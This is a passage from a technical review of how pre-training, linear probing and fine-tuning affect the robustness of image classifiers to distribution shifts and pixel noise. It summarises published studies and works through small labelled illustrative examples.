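The quantity of pre-training data mattered most, although 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, were enough for a clear gain. The subject of the images mattered little. Pre-training on inanimate objects helped as much as pre-training on animals, even though the task contained only animals. The benefit of more data had a limit, since CLIP models trained on 15 million to 400 million image-text pairs fell on the same line as networks pre-trained on ImageNet.

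The weaker results with fractals suggest that pre-training images should look at least broadly like the task's images. Ramanujan and colleagues did not try a task whose images differ from photographs as much as handwritten digits do. They also leave open why pre-training adds effective robustness on iWildCam but not on satellite images. Miller and colleagues had suggested that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

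Pre-training also helps on shifts that researchers can strengthen gradually, such as added snow or a more cartoon-like style. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), pre-training a transformer on ImageNet-21k with labels improved its overall robustness, and self-supervised pre-training followed by fine-tuning improved it further. These results combine all shift strengths, so pre-training could still reduce robustness at some of them.

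### Help with unfamiliar inputs, but not with biased data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer the most developed account of why the benefit varies. They compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that were pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest pre-trained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. None of the 55 had an effective robustness above 1.80% on ImageNet-V2, though some of them showed substantial gains on ImageNet-Sketch.

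Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that pre-training can help when the shifted images could not plausibly have appeared in the task's own training data, but not when they could have. If a classifier learns cats and dogs from daytime photographs, photographs taken at night are new to it, and pre-training may supply features that work in poor light. Now suppose that 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A test set with the proportions reversed contains nothing new, but a classifier that has learned to use the background will fail on it.

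They tested this with four artificial shifts of ImageNet. Two kept the test images within the range of the training images:

- **Spurious tint.** All images had a colour tint. In training, half had a colour specific to their category and the rest had a random one. In the test, every colour was random.
- **Label shift.** Half of the 1,000 categories supplied 20% of the training images but 80% of the test images.

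The other two introduced something new:

- **Unseen tint.** Only the test images had a random tint.
- **Flip.** The test images were upside down.

The researchers fully fine-tuned two pre-trained networks, a CLIP transformer and one pre-trained with labels. Effective robustness was close to zero for the spurious tint and the label shift, but substantial for the unseen tint and the flip. Fitting a linear classifier before full fine-tuning did not change this pattern. The baseline is somewhat narrow because it came from one transformer design at different points in its training.

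The boundary between old and new inputs is also less sharp than the rule implies. When 90% of the training images had their category's colour, pre-training added some effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were so rare in training that they were nearly new.

For natural shifts, they trained a classifier to estimate how likely each test image was to have come from ImageNet. Pre-training helped much more on sketches and artworks that looked unlike ImageNet photographs than on those that resembled them, even after they adjusted for difficulty. Only 162 of the 50,889 sketches resembled ImageNet photographs, so the estimate for that group is rough. On ImageNet-V2, pre-training added very little, even for images that the classifier marked as unlike ImageNet. They suspect that ImageNet-V2 simply has more difficult photographs.

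In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can learn to use gender to predict hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave little effective robustness. The researchers then built a small dataset that paired photographs of women with copies digitally edited to change blond hair to dark or dark hair to blond. Fine-tuning on just 64 of these images produced a classifier that was both accurate and robust. Networks trained from scratch on these images were also robust, but needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy.

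### A theorem about the initial weights

Cohen-Wang and colleagues derived their rule from a simple case that they could solve exactly. Each image is a list x of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x. Gradient descent starts from initial weights w_init, which may be random or pre-trained, and minimises

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x)),

summed over the training images. The theorem assumes that the training images all lie in a subspace W with fewer than d dimensions, and that the loss has a minimum. With a suitable step size, the weights then converge to

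ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W),

where w* lies in W and depends only on the task's training data.

The proof works mainly because the gradient is a linear combination of training images, so every update moves the weights within W and leaves the part orthogonal to W unchanged. Within W, the loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point.

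The orthogonal part adds nothing to the score of a test image inside W, so pre-trained and random starting weights lead to the same prediction. They can lead to different predictions for an image outside W. In clean digit datasets, for example, some pixels near the corners are black in every training image. If black is coded as 0, a linear classifier on the raw pixels receives no gradient for those pixels' weights, which keep their initial values. Gaussian noise makes those pixels vary, so their initial weights begin to affect the score.

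The result holds exactly only for a linear model trained without weight decay. Weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so it would gradually erase the orthogonal part. Miller and colleagues found that the amount of weight decay during fine-tuning affected the trend line on iWildCam, which is consistent with this explanation, although they did not test it.

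### The same formula allows harm

The theorem shows where the initial weights matter, but not whether pre-trained weights are better there. A small invented example, not from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, illustrates how they can be worse.

Suppose clean images vary along only one axis, at +1 for one category and −1 for the other, and training gives that axis a weight of 4. (A minimum at 4 exists if just under 2% of the training labels are wrong.) Noise adds a random amount z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, along a second axis on which all clean images are 0. If the initial weight on that axis is v, training leaves it at v. An image at +1 then scores 4 + v·z, and the classifier makes a mistake with probability

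Φ(−4/|v|).

This is Φ(−1.33), or about 9%, with an initial weight of 3, and Φ(−40), or practically zero, with an initial weight of 0.1.

Pre-training has made the classifier more brittle if the pre-trained weight is 3 and the random one is 0.1, and more robust if the values are swapped. The two classifiers give identical scores to every clean image, so testing them on the training data or a clean test set would not show which is which.

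Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that pre-training can do harm in this way. They describe a network that Salman and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball category, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which does not. Tennis balls in an image strongly affected its predictions, while a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them. The pre-trained network would therefore be less robust if tennis balls began to appear in the test images. The sensitivity remained after fine-tuning, so this harm does not depend on freezing the encoder.

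### Why the digit probes could still do worse

Noisy digits lie outside the clean digits used for training, so by the rule of thumb pre-training should have helped. The theorem removes any outright contradiction, since it allows harm as well as help. It doesn't explain why the harm was so large on digits when pre-training helped with so many other unfamiliar inputs. The studies differ in several ways that might:

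| Study | Use of the pre-trained network | Task | Shift | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear probing | Digits, birds | Noise, rotation, low resolution | Accuracy |
| OpenAI | Zero-shot, linear probing | ImageNet | Natural | Accuracy, robustness gap |
| Taori and colleagues | Mixed | ImageNet | Natural, corruptions, attacks | Effective robustness |
| Miller and colleagues | Mostly fine-tuning | Small photographs, satellite images, wildlife | Mostly natural | Distance from the trend line |
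| Ramanujan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Wildlife | New cameras | Effective robustness, from F1 scores |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | ImageNet, satellite images, faces | Natural, tints, flips | Effective robustness |

Whether a method appears to help can depend on whether it is judged by effective robustness or by accuracy on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on sequences of video frames. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, because adversarial training had also lowered their accuracy on ordinary images.

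On the digits, though, the two measures nearly agree, because the pre-trained networks and those trained from scratch had similar accuracy on clean images. Suppose the ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 99.5% on clean digits and 97% at D1, which would fit the reported gap. CLIP's probe scored 98.1% and 55.4%. If networks trained from scratch follow a line with slope 1 when Φ⁻¹ is applied to both accuracies, one that scored 98.1% on clean digits should score about 92% at D1. CLIP's effective robustness would then be about −36 points, compared with a raw accuracy difference of about −42. The line is only an assumption for noise, but no plausible correction for clean accuracy would remove a deficit this large.

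The type of shift is a more likely explanation. Across the models that Taori and colleagues tested, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, so robustness to natural shifts is weak evidence of robustness to noise. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used artificial tints and flips, but these don't add fine detail as noise does, because a tint changes colours smoothly and a flip only moves pixels.

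The task may matter more. Nearly all the evidence in favour of pre-training comes from photographs, and CLIP was weak on handwritten digits even without noise. OpenAI reports that zero-shot CLIP recognised only 88% of them, compared with 99.75% for people. Training a probe on clean digits recovers most of the missing accuracy, but every frozen encoder Li and colleagues tested still lost much more accuracy to mild noise on digits than on birds. Part of that difference may come from enlarging the digits and their noise together.

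It is not clear that linear probing is responsible for the brittleness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that networks with only a retrained final layer are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, and Kumar and colleagues had found the same when the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large. Li and colleagues suggest that their own result reflects a drawback of freezing, which preserves features that handle the shifted images badly along with the good ones.

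The theorem helps show which feature changes cause a linear probe to fail under noise. In a probe, the inputs x are the encoder's features, so pre-training determines the inputs and not the initial weights. If the linear classifier starts from zero, it ends with no weight outside the span of the clean digits' features. Noise can then change the prediction only through the part of the feature shift that lies in that span. It would do a great deal of harm if the encoder made it resemble a difference between digits, but none if the shift were orthogonal to the span.

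No single difference between the studies is enough to produce the deficit. Pre-trained networks held up much better when the digits were rotated instead of noisy, when the noisy images were photographs of birds, and when full fine-tuning replaced linear probing on noisy photographs. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that features learned from photographs respond badly to noise on digits, and freezing the encoder prevents the task's data from correcting this. But full fine-tuning on clean digits might not correct it either, because the training images contain no noise.

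## Whether further adaptation closes the gap

Training more layers on the same clean digits should shrink the accuracy gap on noisy digits if frozen features are the problem, but most of the gap should remain if pre-training leaves a weakness that later training can't fix. Adding noisy digits to the training set is another way to adapt the network further, but it is a less informative test because noisy digits would help almost any network, including one trained from scratch.

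### How full fine-tuning can distort good features

Freezing an encoder can also preserve robustness. Kumar and colleagues show why with a network of two linear layers. The encoder B turns an input x into features Bx, and the final layer v turns the features into one number, v·Bx. When both layers are fine-tuned, gradient descent changes B only within the subspace S that contains the training inputs, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem, while the final layer adjusts to the changed features. For inputs outside S, the encoder has barely changed, so the final layer no longer fits it.

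An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, the pre-trained encoder computes the single feature x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is 0 in all the training data. Linear probing learns a final weight of 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Full fine-tuning from a final weight of 0 changes both layers and ends with the feature 1.60x₁ + x₂ and a final weight of 1.25. Its output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.

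Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for squared loss and very small training steps. At every moment of fine-tuning, the average squared error on shifted inputs, L_shift, satisfies

√L_shift ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

Here w is the correct linear rule, k is the number of features, and σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ is the largest between the directions the pre-trained encoder uses and the directions missing from the training data, φ is the error in the final layer's starting weights, and ε is the distance between the pre-trained encoder and an ideal one.

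When ε is close to zero and the final layer starts from random weights, the right-hand side is normally positive, so stopping early can't remove the error. In that case, the ratio of linear probing's error to fine-tuning's approaches zero as ε does. When ε is large, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem gives no useful lower bound.

The theorem also suggests a remedy, because φ is small if the final layer starts from good weights. Kumar and colleagues therefore fit a linear probe first, then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the example, the probe already fits the training data, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the output stays correct.

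### Probing, fine-tuning and the two-step method on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten shifts, using CLIP encoders and encoders pre-trained on unlabelled images. In one test, they trained the networks on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, the "bear" class contained black bears and sloth bears during training, and brown bears and polar bears during testing. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

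| Method | Ordinary images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, which differ least from the original test sets. Probing's lead averaged 6.9 points across all ten shifts but varied widely. It led by 24.2 points on the sketch task, 18.2 on ImageNet-R and 17.9 on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. Over the other seven shifts, its average lead was only 1.2 points.

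Early stopping did not make fine-tuning as accurate as probing. Even when the researchers chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the shifted images, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and probing 67.1%. On the animal task, fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for ordinary images and 0.0167 for shifted ones, so the predicted difference exists but is small. The two-step method moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009, which is better evidence that starting from a fitted final layer limits changes to the encoder.

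None of the ten shifts was pixel noise. The results explain why someone might prefer a frozen encoder, but they apply to noisy digits only if the encoder's features are good on them.

### What follows when the features are poor

Kumar and colleagues tested that condition by switching to an encoder with about 10% lower accuracy on ImageNet. Probing had beaten fine-tuning on the shifted animal photographs by 82.2% to 77.8% with the better encoder, but fine-tuning won by 71% to 66% with the weaker one. Which method does better can therefore depend on the encoder, even when the task and the shift stay the same.

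Li and colleagues present their noise result as the counterpart to this finding. They argue that noisy digits differ so much from the pre-training data that the features are no longer good, and that linear probing then produces extremely brittle classifiers. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't include a fully fine-tuned encoder as a control, so their results don't show that fine-tuning would have done better.

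The two-layer network gives some idea of what to expect. Change the example so that the correct output is 2x₁ and x₂ is pure noise, which is 0 in every clean image. Suppose the pre-trained encoder computes x₁ + 3x₂, while the network trained from scratch starts with the much smaller feature 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂. Where the final layer has no fitted weights to start from, it starts at 0. All four methods below fit the clean data exactly, but they pass on very different amounts of noise:

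| Method | Final weight on x₁ | Final weight on the noise, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | 6 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 2 | 6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 3.75 |
| Training from scratch | 2 | 0.14 |

Full fine-tuning helps here because it increases the encoder's response to x₁, so the final weight can be smaller, which also reduces the noise. It can't remove the noise, because clean data never change the encoder's response to x₂. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning doesn't help at all, because the probe leaves no error for fine-tuning to correct. The digit probes were already accurate on clean images, so fine-tuning would have had little to correct there too.

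The numbers depend on the invented starting weights, and an encoder that initially responded little to x₂ would have no problem to fix. A real convolutional network also applies the same filters all over the image, so training on clean strokes may change some of the weights that noise activates. Still, the example shows that freezing and pre-training may both contribute to the gap, in which case full fine-tuning on clean digits could close only part of it.

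### Robustness can fade during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also remove robustness the encoder started with. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested networks on new photographs and artworks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Some networks were pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10; others were pre-trained on larger datasets and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

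The effective robustness of the pre-trained networks rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness. Larger networks and larger pre-training datasets gave higher peaks. At their peak, the pre-trained networks correctly classified about 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong.

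Accuracy on the shifted images kept rising even as effective robustness declined. Andreassen and colleagues also report similar results whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. Training only the last layer leaves the encoder unchanged, so distortion of the encoder can't be the full explanation. None of the several methods they tried kept effective robustness high at high accuracy. They deliberately excluded artificial corruptions, so whether robustness to noise follows the same curve is unknown.

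Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, found outright losses of accuracy. They collected eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, unusual viewpoints and ImageNet-C. They fine-tuned each network on one variant, measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight. The table shows the average change in percentage points. Weight averaging, in the last row, takes a weighted average of a network's weights before and after fine-tuning.

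| Method | ImageNet transformer | OpenAI's CLIP transformer | ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −38.0 | −5.2 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −2.0 | −11.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | +2.3 | −36.9 | −5.1 |
| Weight averaging | +3.6 | −18.1 | +1.2 |

Full fine-tuning lowered the average of OpenAI's CLIP transformer on the eight variants from about 61% to about 23%, while the ImageNet transformer's average barely changed, from about 42% to about 43%. A CLIP transformer trained on two billion LAION images lost just as much as OpenAI's.

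Feature distortion from a random final layer can't explain this collapse, because Hwang and colleagues had already trained every network on ImageNet, so each one started with a working classifier for the same categories. That may be why probing first, which had worked well for Kumar and colleagues, recovered only about one point for CLIP. The main experiments also used one learning rate for all the networks, which may have been too high for the CLIP models.

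The ResNet-50 is an exception. Linear probing, which freezes the encoder, reduced its accuracy more than twice as much as full fine-tuning did, so freezing was not the safer choice for the kind of network that lost the most accuracy on noisy digits. But noise was only a small part of these tests, and the study included no networks trained from scratch on the new images. It shows that full fine-tuning is a risky remedy for CLIP, but not how it would work on digits.

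### Which layers to train on corrupted images

Training on some of the corrupted images is a more direct remedy. Li and colleagues' ImageNet probe became much more robust once its training data included mild noise, and fine-tuning on LAION-C's distortions brought similarly large gains. Neither result shows which layers need to change.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one block of layers at a time and froze the rest. Their CIFAR-10 network was a 26-layer ResNet trained from scratch on clean photographs. They adapted it with 1,000 labelled images for each of 14 corruptions at the highest severity. They also adapted an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 5,000 images for each of 15 corruptions. The table shows average percentage accuracy on new corrupted images.

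| Layers trained on corrupted images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 18.2 |
| All layers | 79.9 | 50.7 |
| First block only | 82.8 | 51.6 |

Most of the gain came simply from training on corrupted images. Restricting training to the first block added another 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on ImageNet, and the advantage on CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of corrupted images grew. The researchers think full fine-tuning overfits a small dataset and overwrites later layers that were already good enough.

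If a corruption multiplies every image by an invertible matrix A, the first layer of a two-layer network can provably undo it. Replacing the first layer's weights B with BA⁻¹ gives (BA⁻¹)(Ax) = Bx, so the later layer receives the same input as before. Retraining only the last layer can fail, because the frozen first layer may already have discarded the information. Blur and changes in brightness can take this form, but random noise can't, because it differs in every image and no fixed matrix can subtract it. A first layer can at most average some of it away. The case for retraining early layers to handle noise therefore rests on the experiments, which report averages over many corruptions.

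Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests a way to locate the fault in a network. They damaged a CIFAR-10 network by adding random numbers to the weights of one block, then retrained different parts of it. When the damage was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. When the damage was in the last layer, retraining that layer alone was enough. The same comparison on noisy digits would show whether refitting the classifier recovers as much accuracy as retraining the early layers.

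They also tried adapting the network without labels, by adjusting it to make more confident predictions on the corrupted test images. When the adjustments accumulated from image to image, training all the layers reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.5% to 1.8%, while training only the first block raised it to 49.0%. Full fine-tuning seems especially dangerous without labels.

Training on a corruption may improve accuracy only on that corruption. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a pre-trained transformer on 10,000 photographs with either Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur. Training on blur raised accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, and training on noise also raised accuracy on noisy photographs. Neither had much effect on the other corruption or on clean photographs. So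 a pre-trained encoder can learn to handle noise without becoming more robust in general, much as networks trained from scratch did in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments.

Training a model on strong examples of one type of corruption may also prepare it for milder ones. Li and colleagues trained networks from scratch on clean digits and very noisy ones, and found that the networks also handled milder noise. With rotation, however, adding the most strongly rotated digits could lower accuracy at small angles. If pre-trained encoders behave the same way, adapting them to noise would not require examples of every strength.

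### Combining a frozen encoder with a trained one

Two recent methods try to keep the benefits of pre-training while fixing its weaknesses. *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (Xu, Nakada and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFINE, which places a small new network next to the frozen encoder. The new network learns from the task's own images, and a classifier uses features from both networks. In the paper's image experiments, the trainable part was about 5% of the size of the frozen model.

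The new network is meant to learn whatever the frozen features lack. Xu and colleagues proved that, for a regression problem with a smooth target, REFINE's error shrinks at least as fast with more training data as the error of a linear probe or a network trained from scratch, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their most extreme test, they gave 80% of the pre-training images random labels. A linear probe then scored 19.5% on CIFAR-10, while REFINE scored 56.6%, the same as a network without transfer. On handwritten digits, after pre-training on a different collection of digits, REFINE scored 70.0%, compared with 67.0% for the probe and 62.1% without transfer.

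The guarantee concerns how fast the error falls, so REFINE can still do worse than training without transfer on a particular dataset. After pre-training on CIFAR-100, it scored 54.4% on CIFAR-10, far above the probe's 38.9% but below the 56.6% of the network trained without transfer.

A more serious limitation for noisy digits is that the theorem assumes test images come from the same distribution as the task's training images. The experiments studied flaws in the pre-training data, such as wrong labels or unbalanced categories. One test added noise to images, but only during pre-training and together with swapped labels. No test added noise to the images the final classifier had to recognise.

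REFINE seems unlikely to protect against such noise. If noise changes the frozen features by δ and the new network's features by δ′, the score changes by v·δ + u·δ′, where v and u are the classifier's weights on the frozen and new features, respectively. Training on clean digits lowers v only if the frozen features are unhelpful on clean digits, and the probes show they are very helpful. The classifier could therefore keep relying on them and fail at D1 for the same reason a probe does.

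### Training an encoder to ignore noise

Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, attack δ directly. They start with two copies of a self-supervised transformer. The teacher stays frozen and receives clean photographs, while the student receives distorted versions of the same photographs and learns to reproduce the teacher's features. The main part of the penalty is

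‖h_student(noisy image) − h_teacher(clean image)‖²,

where h is the list of features that describes the whole image. Two further terms match the features of each patch and the parts of the image to which the network gives weight. This stage needs no labels.

The researchers then fine-tuned the student on labelled images with the same distortion and compared it with an ordinary copy of the transformer fine-tuned on the same images. These are accuracies under Gaussian noise, in per cent:

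| Task and noise | Fine-tuning only | Distillation, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet categories, noise of 0.3 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| 100 ImageNet categories, noise of 0.5 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| STL-10 (everyday objects), noise of 0.5 | 80.0 | 92.1 |
| Tissue slides, noise of 0.5 | 55.9 | 65.2 |

On the scale of the digit experiments, noise of 0.3 is close to D4 and noise of 0.5 is slightly beyond D6, so these are severe tests. Plain fine-tuning on noisy images did well on ImageNet, and distillation added only one or two points. Distillation helped much more on STL-10, which has just 5,000 training images. A student that has already learned to ignore noise seems to need fewer noisy examples of the new task.

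Distillation may help with other corruptions too. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) reports that a ResNet-50 distilled from a larger network was at least as robust as fine-tuned networks with 101 and 152 layers.

Alexis and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each known distortion, and always fine-tuned and tested it with the same type of distortion. Unlike in the digit experiments, they did not fit a classifier on clean images and then add noise. They also did not include a network trained from scratch. Their results show that a pre-trained transformer can learn to handle strong noise, which is evidence against the weakness being permanent, but they don't show that such an encoder would still ignore noise after adapting to a new task with only clean images.

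### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared training from scratch, linear probing, partial fine-tuning and full fine-tuning on one task under graded noise. The existing studies each cover part of it:

| Study | Methods compared | Pixel noise in the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | From scratch, linear probing | Ten strengths |
| Kumar and colleagues | Linear probing, full fine-tuning, both in turn | None |
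| Andreassen and colleagues | From scratch, last layer only, full fine-tuning | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Single blocks, full fine-tuning | Mostly within an average over corruptions |
| Hwang and colleagues | Linear probing, partial and full fine-tuning | Only as part of ImageNet-C |
| Gao and colleagues | Full fine-tuning on noise or blur | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | No transfer, linear probing, partial fine-tuning, REFINE | None |
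| Alexis and colleagues | Full fine-tuning on noise, with and without distillation | Two main strengths |

Kim and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison in their work on input scaling, which covered both training from scratch and full fine-tuning on the same five datasets. But the networks trained from scratch were ResNet-50s and the fine-tuned ones were transformers, so a difference between them could come from the architecture.

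The digit experiments have a smaller problem of the same kind. Li and colleagues randomly shifted and distorted the digits when training their transformer from scratch, but not when training the ResNet-50. The extra variety may have made the transformer more robust to noise, so the ResNet-50 gives the fairer comparison. It also had the largest gap, and no published result shows how much of that gap would remain after fine-tuning all of the pre-trained ResNet-50's weights on the same clean digits.

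## Whether the gap appears with newer encoders and on other tasks

The digit experiments used ResNet-50s and transformers that were either pre-trained on ImageNet or taken from OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models. Researchers have since released much stronger encoders, and few tasks involve enlarging tiny drawings to eight times their width. The accuracy gap could therefore be specific to old encoders on an unusual task. This is hard to check because most evaluations of new encoders leave out networks trained from scratch, and the studies that include them mostly use shifts other than pixel noise.

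### Early comparisons on distorted photographs

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered photographs, including sketches and blurred or noisy pictures. Twenty-four of the models were standard convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, so on these photographs they count as trained from scratch. Standard networks trained on larger datasets (14 million to 940 million images) were more accurate on average. Dataset size had a bigger effect than network design.

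Geirhos and colleagues also tested eight self-supervised networks on noise. Most did about as badly as ordinary supervised networks, but three versions of SimCLR did much better on uniform noise. SimCLR's training randomly crops, mirrors, recolours and blurs the photographs but doesn't add noise. Supervised networks trained on the same alterations were just as robust. A network can therefore become more robust to noise without training on any, which counts against a strict version of the rarity hypothesis. Blurring may have helped by making the networks depend less on fine detail, but the comparison changed all the alterations at once, so it can't isolate the effect of blurring.

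*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) also suggests that the training procedure affects robustness. It compared CLIP with Noisy Student, a network trained with deliberately added noise. CLIP did better on natural shifts and Noisy Student on artificial ones, possibly because Noisy Student's training images had been altered more.

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) found that two supervised networks beat two CLIP models on most ImageNet robustness tests, with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as the exceptions. But the supervised networks were also 18 to 19 points ahead on ordinary photographs. They had been fine-tuned on ImageNet's categories, while the CLIP models were zero-shot, and Vishniakov and colleagues think this explains much of the supervised networks' advantage. The supervised networks were also pre-trained, on ImageNet-21k,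 so the study compares two kinds of pre-training and has no from-scratch baseline.

### Newer encoders on ImageNet-C

The best recent encoders handle corrupted photographs well even when frozen. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a self-supervised encoder with seven billion parameters and reports ImageNet-C results for linear probes trained on clean ImageNet photographs. The standard ImageNet-C score, where lower is better, divides a network's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, so it is not a percentage of wrong answers.

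| Frozen encoder | Pre-training uses text | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | No | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Yes | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | No | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| AIMv2 | Yes | 87.9% | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | No | 85.9% | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | Yes | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| Franca | No | 84.8% | 40.0 |

SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs, but its corruption error was about 50% higher. Training on captions does not explain the difference, because Perception Encoder also trains on captions, as CLIP does, and had the second-lowest corruption error.

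More web data doesn't reliably help with corruptions either. *DINOv2* (2023) compares OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion image-text pairs, with iBOT, a smaller self-supervised encoder trained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. With linear probes, OpenCLIP scored 87.8% on the artworks of ImageNet-R and iBOT scored 51.0%. But on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, iBOT did slightly better, with 43.9 to OpenCLIP's 45.3. These probes used images 224 pixels wide and those in *DINOv3* used images 448 or 512 pixels wide, so scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

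Robustness depends heavily on the size of the encoder. In *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024), DINOv2's ImageNet-C score improved from 54.3 for the small version to 42.8 for the medium and 31.4 for the large, while clean accuracy rose by only 5.1 points between the small and large versions. In the same paper, new encoders of these three sizes, trained with larger DINOv2 models as teachers and only ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, scored 50.5, 38.6 and 29.9, a little better than the originals. A network can evidently acquire this robustness without training on DINOv2's large dataset itself, though its teacher did.

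None of these comparisons includes a network trained from scratch on ImageNet in the ordinary way, and the scores average results for noise with those for blur, weather and compression. For noise alone, a DINOv2 probe lost 4.4 points on ImageNet, which is encouraging. The LAION-C paper also questions whether ImageNet-C is still unfamiliar to encoders trained on web images.

### Why a good ImageNet-C score may not carry over to digits

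If Li and colleagues had tested only on photographs, the older encoders would have looked fairly robust too. At D1, the ImageNet ResNet-50 lost less accuracy on birds than two of the other three encoders, but it lost the most of all four on digits. CLIP's transformer lost the least on both. The comparison covers only four encoders, but it shows that an encoder's robustness on photographs can be a poor guide to its robustness on digits.

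Nern and colleagues found a similar effect when they moved a task away from an encoder's pre-training data. They applied increasingly strong corruptions to the images of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and measured how well adversarial robustness transferred from the encoder to a linear probe. The loss under attack rose from 2.1 to 2.44 in one series of corruptions and from 2.1 to 2.73 in another. The encoder's features also became more sensitive to attacks. The effect could be larger for digits, which differ from photographs much more than mildly corrupted photographs do, but these results concern attacks, not random noise.

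DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 could therefore do well on ImageNet-C and still be brittle on noisy digits. No one appears to have published a test in which a linear classifier is trained on one of these encoders using clean digits, then compared on noisy digits with a network trained from scratch.

### Robot control with and without pre-training

Research on robot control offers more direct comparisons. A robot's policy turns camera images into actions. Researchers can train an encoder from scratch together with the policy, or train the policy on features from a frozen, pre-trained encoder, much as they would train a linear probe.

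Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, compared the two approaches on simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. The policies learned by copying recorded demonstrations. The from-scratch encoder had only a few layers, while the three frozen encoders were a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and two networks trained on images of people interacting with objects. On the ordinary tasks, the from-scratch encoder was about as good as the best frozen one. The researchers then changed the colours of the scene or put a moving video in the background, without any further training. The scores below are normalised returns, which measure the reward a policy collects:

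| Encoder | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, trained with altered colours | 53.1 | 33.0 |
| From scratch, trained with other pictures blended in | 39.3 | 46.6 |
| Best frozen encoder | 37.2 | 9.2 |

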